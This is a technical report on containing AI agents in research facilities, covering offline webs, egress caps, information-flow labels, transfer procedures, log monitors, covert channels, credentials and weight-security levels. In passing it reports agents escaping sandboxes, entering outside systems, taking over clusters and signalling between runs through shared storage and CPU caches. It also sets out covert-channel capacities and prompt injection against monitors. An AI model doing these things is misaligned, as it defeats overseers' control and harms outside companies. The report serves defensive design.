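A designer may be tempted to make an exception at the fourth step and fetch missing pages from the live site, as a conventional web cache does. That would make the offline service another package store. Even fetching a harmless page sends the requested address outside, and an agent could put a secret in that address. To add missing pages, an operator can collect the failed requests, have staff review them and download the pages later through a separate system.

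Missing pages also affect how agents behave. On May 8, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on several online files it couldn't open. It worked on the problem for a long time, then tried to get through Artifactory. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. An offline web could accidentally create thousands of impossible tasks, because a question written for the live web may depend on one page that nobody saved. Before a run starts, software can check that the collection has the pages each task needs and remove the tasks that fail. The agent should also be able to report a missing page without losing more reward than it would for a wrong answer.

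If two runs share a simulated site, such as a forum, agents in one run can leave messages for agents in the other, as they did in the package service. Each run should get its own copy of anything that agents can change, and the operator should delete that copy after the run. All runs can share stored pages if agents can only read them.

An offline web protects outsiders better than an allowlist does because a command sent to an imitation website can't damage the real one. It protects the facility less, because the service that provides it has to process whatever requests the agents send and could contain flaws of its own. The service and all its connections still belong on the graph.

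### Restrictions outside OpenAI

Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which credits TechCrunch. InfoCom gives the same timing. Anthropic had its own reason, having found three cases in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems during cyber tests. These accounts give no technical design to compare with OpenAI's, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic also closed indirect routes.

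The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI identified 19 events in which agents acted outside the simulation. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Written instructions were the only boundary between the agents and outside systems, so these events did not involve a firewall failure.

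AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists tighter internet controls among the changes, along with live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs its tests.

On November 12, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises other organisations on tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with reduced safeguards. It doesn't cover systems already in ordinary use. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI's figures support this warning, although they also show that prompts help. After the breach, OpenAI found that the customer version of ChatGPT's harness and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less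 likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But a 100-fold reduction among the about 700 agents that joined the July attack would still have left about seven, and one may be enough to find a way out.

The Australian guidance also recommends *threat modelling*, which means working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. Drawing the graph is one way to do this for network access. The guidance further recommends giving agents few permissions, using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests, so it is more useful for deciding who must do this work than for choosing firewall rules.

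### Limits on outgoing data

Even a well-protected facility has to send some data out, if only the answers to customers' questions. A *bandwidth cap* limits how fast data can leave. The time needed to remove a file is its size divided by the permitted rate:

time = size ÷ rate

At a cap of 10 megabytes a second, copying out one terabyte of weights takes about 28 hours. The 200-gigabit network card described earlier could move the same weights in about forty seconds. The cap only slows the theft, but it gives monitors and staff more than a day to detect it and cut the connection.

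| Data | Size | Time at 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model's weights | 1 terabyte | 28 hours |
| The same weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 gigabytes | 7 hours |
| A private file that agents downloaded in July | 731 megabytes | 73 seconds |
| A password or access key | 100 bytes | 0.00001 seconds |

The right cap depends on how long detection takes. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. At 10 megabytes a second, an intruder could have removed 9.5 terabytes in that time, or nine copies of the weights. Keeping the total under one terabyte would have required a cap of about 1 megabyte a second. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30. If both targets were met,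 an intruder moving data at the same 10 megabytes a second would get 36 gigabytes in that hour, less than 4 percent of the weights.

The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of everything that could carry the weights. If 100 workloads each have a limit of 10 megabytes a second, together they can send a gigabyte a second, enough to copy a terabyte of weights in 17 minutes. A thief might also stay far below the limit. At a tenth of a megabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes 116 days, so the operator also needs to limit the total sent over weeks or months. OpenAI's redesign includes *volumetric detection*, which raises an alarm when a connection carries an unusual amount of data. This interferes less with legitimate work than a cap does, but the data keeps flowing until a person or an automated system responds.

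Caps are easiest to set where the normal output is text. A service that sends 1,000 four-kilobyte replies a second needs only 4 megabytes a second. Sending video or copying checkpoints to a second site would need far more. The operator can copy checkpoints over a fast private link that leads only to the second site, but that site then needs an equally strict cap on its own outside connections.

A cap on outbound traffic does almost nothing to protect small secrets. An access key can be sent out in far less time than anyone would need to react, and an outsider with the key may be able to do more damage than the agent could. Short-lived credentials limit this problem because a stolen key soon stops working. A cap also doesn't prevent an attack on another company, since the commands can be very short, so preventing one requires closing the route.

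## What may pass from one zone to another

An operator can't seal off its zones completely, because work in one zone often depends on what another produces. Most of what passes between zones is one of six kinds of material.

| Material | Usual journey | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | From training to testing and use | Theft, or faults that nobody has found yet |
| Training data | From the web, staff or another model into training | Examples that teach harmful behaviour |
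| Model-written code | From a sandbox into the company's software | A hidden harmful function |
| Test results | From testers to reviewers | Leaked test answers or false scores |
| Logs | From every zone to monitors and investigators | Secrets in the text, or text that misleads its reader |
| Messages between agents | Between agents working on the same task | Coordination between runs that should be separate |

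A transfer can leak a secret from one zone or bring something harmful into the other. Computer scientists wrote rules against both in the 1970s.

### Rules for secrecy and integrity

The US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could safely share. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical model of such a computer. In the finished model, every program and every piece of data has a secrecy level, and two rules apply:

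read only if secrecy(program) ≥ secrecy(data)

write only if secrecy(program) ≤ secrecy(data)

The first rule keeps a program from reading secrets above its level, and the second keeps it from copying secrets to a lower level. Bell (1974) explains in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the series, that a program able to read a secret file and write to a public one might mix their contents. The computer would still list the second file as public, so its records would no longer show where the secrets were.

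The write rule applies to programs rather than people. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the example of an honest employee whose text editor comes from an outsider and secretly copies every file it opens. An AI agent resembles the editor because the person directing it can't be sure what it will copy.

Biba, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, reversed the two rules to protect data from tampering. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), data has a high integrity level if tampering with it would do great damage, and a program has a high level if it is trusted not to tamper:

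read only if integrity(program) ≤ integrity(data)

write only if integrity(program) ≥ integrity(data)

A trusted program therefore can't take in untrustworthy data, and an untrusted program can't alter important data. The report proves that information can't end up at a higher integrity level than it started from, however many programs pass it on. The proof assumes that the operator assigned the levels correctly. The rules also can't stop a bad program from producing bad data. Purdue University's *Access Control* points out that a program can do this without reading anything, whereas it has to read a secret before it can leak it.

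### Why one scale isn't enough

Suppose an operator gives everything a single level and applies both pairs of rules to it. To read a file, a program would need a level at least as high as the file's and also no higher:

level(program) ≥ level(data) and level(program) ≤ level(data)

Both are true only if the levels are equal, and the same goes for writing. Nothing can then move between levels.

MITRE illustrates the problem with a database of transport routes between US states. Many ordinary programs use it, and military planners would depend on it in an emergency, so everyone should be able to read it but almost no one should be able to change it. No single level allows this combination of access, which an AI facility's package store also needs.

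Separate labels for secrecy and integrity solve this. Information may then move to data with equal or higher secrecy and equal or lower integrity. With two levels of each, there are four combinations:

| Example | Secrecy | Integrity | Where its contents may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software packages | Low | High | Anywhere |
| The company's source code | High | High | Data with the same labels, or high secrecy and low integrity |
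| Downloaded web pages | Low | Low | Data with the same labels, or high secrecy and low integrity |
| An unreviewed model's code and logs | High | Low | Only data with the same labels |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) combines the labels in the same way for AI agents. The scheme can stay manageable, as in a design Sandhu describes for an ordinary business computer system, which used only nine of 192 possible combinations. The labels set only the outer limits, so a workload whose labels allow it to read approved packages can do so only if reading them is also among its permitted activities.

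The last row, the unreviewed model's output, is the difficult one. This output is secret because the model has closed weights and may have seen confidential data, and untrusted because nobody has finished checking the model. Under the rules, nothing the model writes can reach a reviewed zone, even if it is excellent.

### Controlled exceptions

Useful transfers therefore need exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that *declassification* releases selected secret information to a less secret place, and *endorsement* lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. Approving a model at a review gate endorses its weights.

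Bell allowed exceptions only for programs shown not to leak information between levels. An operator can follow this by allowing only a small *transfer service* to move material between two zones. Sandhu notes that this arrangement falls outside the normal rules, because secrets may reach the public side through the service but never directly. The service has to be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, since a flaw in it would undo the rules on both sides.

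Labels are harder to maintain with language models than with ordinary programs. A model draws on everything in its context (the text it is working from), and nobody can reliably tell which part influenced a given sentence. If the context holds a confidential file and a web page, all later output has to count as both secret and untrusted. Over a long session, almost everything the model writes would end up in the last row of the table. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries from each source. These estimates can be wrong, so for valuable secrets it is safer to split the work between two sessions and never mix the sources.

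### An unreviewed model writes code for a reviewed zone

Suppose the imaginary facility's new model repairs a tool that the reviewed coding assistant uses. The repair might include a function that stays inactive during tests and later copies confidential files. MITRE's rules treat running a program as a form of reading, so the reviewed zone must not run the code without endorsement. Ordinary security levels don't prevent such code from running. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a harmful program introduced at a low secrecy level can usually run at any higher one, because restricting programs to the level where they were installed would make legitimate software inconvenient to install.

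A workable procedure has six steps:

1. The sandbox exports a patch, which is plain source text that changes named files. The transfer service rejects compiled programs, unlisted files and anything over a size limit.
2. A one-way link carries the patch to a separate machine for checking. The link has a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no return path.
3. A scanner looks for access keys, new network connections, new packages and long strings that could hide data.
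4. A clean machine without credentials builds the program from source and runs tests that the model couldn't alter.
5. An engineer who knows the tool reads the patch and approves that exact version.
6. The service signs the approved version and records which checkpoint wrote it, what the request was, which checks it passed and who approved it.

The one-way link matters because a model that received every rejection could keep changing a harmful patch until one version passed. The sender also gets no confirmation that a patch arrived, so it has to send each one several times or add error correction. If the engineer wants a revision, staff can start a new job with written instructions.

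Human approval is the slowest step. If an engineer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, and ten agents each produce ten 1,000-line patches a day, reading one day's patches takes about 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. Most code doesn't need to leave the contained zone, though, because an agent often writes it only to complete a task there. Approval should also be limited to a stated use, so approving a patch for a charting tool doesn't allow it into the control plane.

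The scanner can't remove every secret. A 50-kilobyte patch has room for more than 1,500 access keys of 32 bytes each, and a model could disguise them as test data. If the company later wants to publish the code, it needs a separate decision to declassify it.

### One model's outputs train another

Training a new model on an unreviewed model's outputs breaks neither pair of rules if the new model takes on the same labels. But it can cause problems at review, because the new model may have learned the first model's mistakes or ways of cheating. The outputs may also contain answers to a test that reviewers plan to use, which would make the new model's score meaningless.

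Filtering works only on faults that someone can recognise. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the fault was invisible. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

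A student model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 percent when the researchers used the model's standard opening instruction, and in up to 97.9 percent when they used one that called the model ChatGPT. The numbers had passed a strict format check. When the researchers trained a student with the standard instruction but tested it with no opening instruction, the figure was at most about 13 percent. The effect appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and not when the researchers trained all the weights. One of the models they tried, Llama 3.1, didn't show it at all.

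Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on behaviour, and their evidence is good for the small open models they tested. It is weaker for the OpenAI models in which earlier researchers found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. An operator needn't assume that every output transmits every trait, but a clean format doesn't prove that an output is safe.

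The transfer procedure should begin with a request for the narrowest output that suffices, such as a category instead of an explanation. The transfer service removes malformed examples and anything that matches a reserved test. Engineers then train two small models, one on the new data and one on similar data from another source, and give both the same behavioural tests. These trials should use the same training method and opening instructions as the planned run, because the wolf result changed so much with both. If the tests show no worrying difference, the person responsible for the data approves the batch. The full-size student still stays in the contained zone until it passes its own review.

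Reading a random sample of the data can find common faults but usually misses rare ones. If 100 of a million examples are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

Every batch also needs a *provenance record*, which lists the checkpoint that produced it, the prompts, the filters and every model trained on it. MITRE's report describes a similar record for files, in which each file carries the lowest integrity level of anything that has influenced it:

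new level = min(old level, source's level)

The record prevents nothing, as the report acknowledges, but it lets an operator that withdraws a model's approval find that model's students.

### A reviewed monitor reads an unreviewed model's logs

Strict integrity rules would forbid a trusted monitor from reading an untrusted model's logs, but the monitor has to read them. The danger is *prompt injection*, where a model follows instructions contained in text it should only examine. A log might include a sentence telling the monitor to rate the session harmless. Training the monitor to ignore such sentences isn't enough. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences against injection.

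A design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 divides the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, while a privileged model has tools but never sees the text. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a more flexible version that lets the reading model use some tools and restricts them according to what it has read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) similarly checks labels before each tool call and permits consequential actions only when the context is trusted. A log monitor rarely needs that flexibility, and ordinary software can take the privileged model's place:

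1. The harness, rather than the model, writes each log entry. It records the time, workload, tool and command in fixed fields and keeps the model's own text in a separate one.
2. The log accepts new entries but no changes, and a one-way link copies it to the monitor's zone.
3. The quarantined monitor reads the entries and returns a severity from 1 to 4, one of eight categories and the number of the suspicious entry.
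4. Ordinary software checks that the answer has the right form, then alerts staff or pauses the job.

The severity and category have 32 possible combinations, so together they carry only five bits of information. A 2,000-character explanation could carry up to 16,000 bits, enough for a stolen key or new instructions aimed at the next reader. Investigators will sometimes want the explanation, but they should treat it as untrusted text and not paste it into an agent that has tools.

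The monitor should be able to restrict a job but never approve one or give it more access. Deceiving the monitor can then cause only a false alarm or a missed alarm. Missed alarms are more serious, so simple software should also check the fixed fields, for example by reporting every blocked connection whatever the monitor decides. Staff can also read a random sample of the sessions the monitor rated harmless.

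### The confinement problem

Labels and transfer services govern the routes that designers intended for information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson points out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves no evidence. In an AI facility, the operator is the customer and the untrusted program is an agent, which might leak data to another agent or to an outsider.

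Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds. *Storage channels* use something that one program can change and another can check. *Legitimate channels* carry extra information hidden in an output that has to leave anyway, such as the bill for the program's services. *Covert channels* use side effects, such as how busy the program keeps the computer.

Even permission to read a file can create a storage channel. Many systems stop anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open. A program can therefore signal a 1 by opening a file, or a 0 by leaving it closed, to another program that tries to open it. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the two programs can exchange a message of any length without writing any data to the files.

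Total isolation would prevent these leaks, but Lampson considers it impractical because a program needs the operating system to do almost anything. He proposes instead that any untrusted program a confined program calls must also be confined, and that the customer should decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. A test operator could apply the second idea by releasing every score at midnight, rounded to a whole percentage. The release time would then carry no information, and each score from 0 to 100 would carry less than seven bits.

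Controlling side effects in this way may require the system to slow every program to a fixed pace. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by the security researcher Steven Lipner, who concluded that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow it unreasonably. Lampson suggested a less demanding option, limiting how much a covert channel can carry.

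### How much a slow channel can carry

A channel that carries one bit a second sends 86,400 bits a day. At eight bits to a byte, that is 10,800 bytes, or 10.8 kilobytes. Whether this matters depends on the secret:

| Secret | At 0.01 bits a second | At 1 bit a second | At 1 million bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 7 hours | 4 minutes | Less than a millisecond |
| Answers to 1,000 four-choice questions | 2.3 days | 33 minutes | 2 milliseconds |
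| One terabyte of weights | 25 million years | 250,000 years | 93 days |

Slowing a channel to one bit a second, like capping ordinary traffic, protects the weights but not the keys or the test answers. The fastest column is realistic, since Sandhu reports that covert channels can reach several million bits a second if nobody has tried to limit them. In his example, one program takes up a large amount of memory, and another detects this when its own request for memory fails. The shared-processor channel that OpenAI's agents found is of the same kind.

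Other jobs on the machine disturb these signals, but noise only slows the channel. If a channel sends *r* bits a second and flips each one with probability *p*, the most it can reliably carry is:

capacity = r × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

If one bit in ten arrives wrong, a channel that sends one bit a second can still carry 0.53 bits of information a second, or about 5.7 kilobytes a day. Running many channels at once can more than offset the loss from errors. A thousand pairs of agents, each with an error-free channel of one bit a second, could move 10.8 megabytes a day.

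Short-lived credentials help protect small secrets, but the best protection is to keep those secrets out of the workload. Dedicated hosts also help, because if all workloads on a host have the same labels, a covert channel between them can't carry data anywhere it wasn't already allowed to go.

### Storage that outlives a run

Lampson's rules begin by requiring a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. Otherwise it could store a customer's data and give it to the program's owner the next time the owner ran it. In AI training, the equivalent of such memory is writable storage that remains after a run ends, such as the package service where OpenAI's agents left notes for one another.

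Storage shared between runs can do harm even if it holds no secrets. Suppose an agent solves a hard task and saves its answer in a shared folder. Agents in later runs can copy the answer, so training rewards them for finding the file, and reviewers overestimate how well the model solves problems. An agent could also leave a faulty script that later agents trust. If 1,000 runs share the folder, each can affect the other 999, which creates 999,000 possible routes from one run to another.

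The rule for simulated websites should therefore apply to all storage. Each run gets its own writable copy, and runs share only what they can't change. Anything worth keeping, such as a score or a finished patch, leaves through the transfer service. The operator also has to look for less obvious places where a run can store data, including build caches, job names and the free space on a shared drive. If a long task saves its disk to resume later, only that task should get the disk back.

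Without shared storage, each run may have to rebuild the same software, which takes some time. Staff can avoid most of that delay by building the software once and providing a read-only copy.

Reinforcement learning updates a model's weights after each batch of runs to improve later runs, so the weights carry information from one run to another. No storage rule can prevent this. A key that an agent sees in one run could, in principle, appear in its output weeks later. A checkpoint therefore needs the highest secrecy level and the lowest integrity level of anything it has learned from, until someone has good evidence for changing them. If a model has trained on the answers to a reserved test, reviewers have to choose another test, even if the operator deleted every file from the run.

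## Permissions, model weights and compute access tiers

Labels on files, checkpoints and jobs protect nothing unless software enforces them. The control plane checks a job's labels before the job starts, then gives the job only the access those labels allow.

### A job from submission to expiry

Suppose a researcher at the imaginary facility wants to run the cyber test of its new model. The job goes through seven steps:

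1. **Person's identity.** The researcher signs in with a password and a hardware security key. The control plane looks up which projects, models and tools she may use.
2. **Request.** She submits a description of the job, which names the checkpoint, safeguards, tools, data, number of accelerators and running time.
3. **Admission check.** The control plane compares the description with the job's labels and with the approval that the reviewers signed. It rejects the job if anything differs, such as an extra tool.
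4. **Placement.** The scheduler chooses a free node in the contained-execution zone. If there isn't one, the job waits.
5. **Workload's identity.** The node proves which zone it belongs to, and an identity service gives the job an identity of its own.
6. **Credentials.** The job uses this identity to obtain a credential that lets it read one checkpoint for 15 minutes. It requests a new one before the old one runs out.
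7. **Expiry.** When the approved running time ends, the control plane stops the job and deletes its sandbox, and the identity service issues no more credentials.

OpenAI described parts of such a system in June 2024. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that the company's research clusters ran on Kubernetes, which schedules containers, and used admission policies to restrict what could run. A tool called AccessManager gave researchers narrow access for a limited time.

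The job needs its own identity because the researcher can do much more than the job should. If it borrowed her credentials, an agent inside it could read her email and all her other projects, and the logs couldn't distinguish her actions from the agent's. With separate identities, the control plane can give the job only the permissions that appear on all three relevant lists:

job's access = person's permissions ∩ workload's approval ∩ zone's rules

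A researcher may be able to read 40 checkpoints and browse the internet, but if the approval for a job names one checkpoint and the zone has no internet connection, the job can read that checkpoint and nothing else. The same limits should apply when an agent submits a job, and the job's access should be no wider than the agent's. Otherwise, an agent in a strict sandbox could ask the scheduler to run the job in a looser one.

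Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A thief who steals a 15-minute credential at a random moment can use it for 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 15 days for a 30-day credential. Renewal puts little load on the identity service, since 10,000 workloads would make about 11 requests a second. But if the service fails for more than 15 minutes, every job that still needs to read weights will stop.

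Short-lived credentials don't help while an agent controls the workload, because the agent can keep renewing them. The operator therefore has to be able to cut off one workload without affecting the others. Shared credentials, like those for OpenAI's package service, make this harder because many runs depend on them.

### Who can approve a job or change its labels

*Least privilege* means giving each person and workload only the access needed for the current task. It is hard to maintain because people rarely ask to have access removed when they no longer need it. If access expires by default, a researcher who changes projects will lose the old permissions even if nobody remembers to revoke them.

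*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable governments, would require two people for sensitive operations on a company's most important models. For operations on weights, at least one of the two would have to be a custodian with the highest staff clearance.

Cryptography can enforce the rule. Suppose *K* is the key that decrypts a checkpoint. One person holds a random number *A* of the same length, and the other holds *B*, which combines the key with *A* bit by bit:

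B = K ⊕ A, so K = A ⊕ B

Someone who has only one of the numbers can't learn anything about the key. The two people should combine their numbers only inside a protected virtual machine, because anyone who can read the resulting key can use it without either of them.

Requiring two people to approve every action would be impractical. If 500 researchers each submit ten jobs a day and a second approval takes two minutes, the second approvals would take about 167 hours of staff time a day. Approvers with that many requests would probably stop reading them. The operator can reserve dual approval for copying weights elsewhere, removing safeguards, adding connections to a zone and lowering a label, and leave ordinary jobs to the admission check. The US government guidance that the draft builds on warns about dual approval where safety requires an immediate response. One person should therefore be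 able to stop a job, even if restarting it requires approval from two.

Anyone who can lower a workload's risk label can remove the protections that depend on it. If a workload could change its own label, an agent that took it over could move it to a zone with internet access. The workload's owner shouldn't be able to change the label either, because they might understate the risk to avoid waiting for a stricter zone. If owners could change labels, so could an intruder who stole an owner's account or a coding agent working under it.

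The job's owner can propose labels, since the owner knows the job best, but a service outside the owner's control should sign the final labels. The control plane should reject any job whose labels lack a valid signature. Even a request for a higher tier needs checking, because the stricter zone may contain more valuable weights.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Before using the Data Safe Haven*, a guide to its software for analysing sensitive data, separates roles for a similar reason. A researcher who was also a system manager could move data in and out, pose as other users or create new accounts.

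### Compute access tiers

A risk tier sets the minimum protection for a workload, while a *compute access tier* sets the maximum that a person or workload may use. The imaginary facility might have three:

| Limit | Exploration | Project | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at once | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Longest run | 4 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Most computing in one run | 32 GPU-hours | 1,536 GPU-hours | 172,032 GPU-hours |
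| Agents at once | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Models | Released models | Models approved for internal use | Unreviewed models, for named jobs |
| Tools | Offline sandbox | Sandbox and approved company systems | Approved test tools, offline |

A student intern might start in the exploration tier, and an engineer building an internal tool might start in the project tier. Users in the frontier tier can access the most dangerous models, but only in the zones that those models' risk tiers require. A senior researcher's entitlement to more accelerators does not justify weakening a sandbox.

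Compute quotas work best against large, unauthorised training runs. Beam's pretraining used about 3.2 million GPU-hours. One person in the project tier, running 64 equally fast GPUs continuously, would need almost six years to match it. A hundred people pooling their quotas could do it in 21 days if they could connect their jobs. The operator therefore has to cap each project's total as well as each person's.

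A limit on parallel agents makes a rare success less likely. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That gives 0.5 percent for the 5 agents in the exploration tier, 4.9 percent for 50 and 63 percent for 1,000. Twenty successive groups of 50 have the same 63 percent chance as one group of 1,000, so a cap on agents running at once also needs a weekly or monthly limit on the total number of agents run. These figures underestimate the risk if agents can share what they learn.

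Quotas do little to prevent harm that takes little computing. Copying weights uses the network but almost no accelerator time, and one command can delete a database. Time limits also do little to prevent harm that happens quickly. The agents' takeover of Hugging Face clusters took less than 13 hours, which would fit inside the project tier's 24-hour limit.

The same quota also allows more work each year. If a new model completes a task with a quarter of the compute, 1,536 GPU-hours will cover four times as many tasks. Operators should therefore examine a request for a stronger model or a new tool more closely than a request for extra hours with existing ones.

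### Security levels for model weights

Access tiers restrict people who have permission to use a model, but the weights also need protection from people without permission. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five security levels (SLs), each defined by the kind of attacker it should probably stop. The table lists some of the measures RAND adds at each level from SL1 to SL4. The SL5 measures come from Thiergart and colleagues' draft.

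| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, managed encryption keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
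| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Offline network, separate enclaves for weights |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. This is a serious gap in a facility where hundreds of employees start jobs that load weights. SL3 reduces the risk partly by removing the need to handle the weights file. Most researchers need to run a model but not to read all of its weights, so they can send inputs through a simple interface and receive only results.

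Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical concern what a model might do, while RAND's security levels, including SL4, concern who might steal it. A company has to connect the two with a rule, for example by requiring SL4 for every model whose loss score is 3. A model can also rank high on one scale and low on the other, as when it is very good at hacking but its weights are public.

RAND's study covers only theft, not tampering with a model or misuse through legitimate access, so a facility could meet SL4 and still contain an agent that attacks another company through a permitted connection. The assignment rule's loss score measures the kind of risk RAND studied, but the risks measured by the action and misuse scores need other protections.

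AI agents also don't fit well on a scale based on human attackers. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against governments to cover much of this threat, but their first draft has no measures specifically for it. An agent starts with valid access, like the insiders in SL3, but a model at OpenAI's Critical level might have hacking skills closer to those of an SL4 attacker.

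The evidence is better for the lower levels than for the higher ones. RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about governments, whose most advanced operations seldom become public. RAND offers its measures as a starting point and doesn't claim that adopting them all will make a company secure.

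### How close companies are to level five

Companies don't publicly state their security levels, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker says model weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fall short of security level 2 (SL2), but expects companies to increasingly move the weights into data centres.

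OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists stronger protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logs. Authorised staff access the weights through interfaces that limit and monitor their use, and models run in sandboxes that restrict outbound traffic by default. Several of these controls resemble SL3 measures, but a list of controls isn't enough to establish a security level, because one unprotected copy of the weights could make them all ineffective.

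No company appears close to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concludes that current best practice falls short of it, and that companies will probably automate AI research before reaching SL5 unless they change course. The institute runs the task force that promotes the level, so it has an interest in emphasising the gap, but the draft standard gives concrete reasons to believe that the gap exists.

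Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. Their design places *weight enclaves*, each confined to one building, inside an offline network that can span several sites. Only code that has passed tests and carries a valid signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Experiments that models write and run themselves stay outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider offline network. Physical hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

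That last rule could make it impossible to train one model across distant sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning might manage with one exchange a day, carried on a drive. They also don't know whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the strongest governments. If they can, the rule might be unnecessary.

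Hardware is another obstacle. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the protections for memory and code depend partly on the host's processor, and the commercial security promises don't cover physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now. Staffing is even harder, because the draft has five clearance levels but private companies can't investigate employees as governments can. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present in the most secure areas at all times. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help.

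The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft, from March 2026, covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to speed up the work. Nevo was also a leading contributor to RAND's study of model weights.

Even SL5 security for model weights would leave some valuable knowledge exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scale to developers' methods for building models. An employee can reveal some of these methods in a short conversation, and no weight enclave can prevent that.

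### Several protection levels on one cloud

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has dealt with a smaller version of the separation problem, because its researchers analyse data ranging from public statistics to confidential health records. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) proposes five tiers of protection, with software that builds a separate environment for each phase of a project.

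| Control | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet from inside | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software packages | Public servers | Internal copy, up to six weeks old | Approved packages only | Approved packages only |
| Where users connect | Anywhere | Institutional network | Controlled offices | Secure room |
| Copying text out | Allowed | Forbidden, but possible | Disabled | Disabled |

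The tier applies to the *work package*, which combines the data with the planned analysis, tools and results. Two datasets that are harmless on their own can identify people when combined, so labelling each dataset separately would miss this risk. A new dataset or purpose creates a new work package, which must be classified again. Classifying work packages is the closest precedent for labelling an AI workload instead of a model.

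Arenas and colleagues also propose putting data into a Tier 3 environment first, so that the people classifying it can inspect it safely. The project's lead and the data's owner classify the work separately and have to agree. From Tier 2 upwards, an independent referee joins them, because the owner is little affected by the delay when a tier is too high, and the researchers bear little of the risk when it is too low. An AI company has the same conflict between its security staff and the team waiting to run a model.

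On usability, Arenas and colleagues mainly argue that too much protection can reduce security. A researcher who finds an environment cumbersome may copy the data to a laptop, which they call a "workaround breach". They therefore keep copies of common software inside the isolated environments and limit delays in updating them. Where a shortcut would be especially tempting, they would block it technically as well as forbid it.

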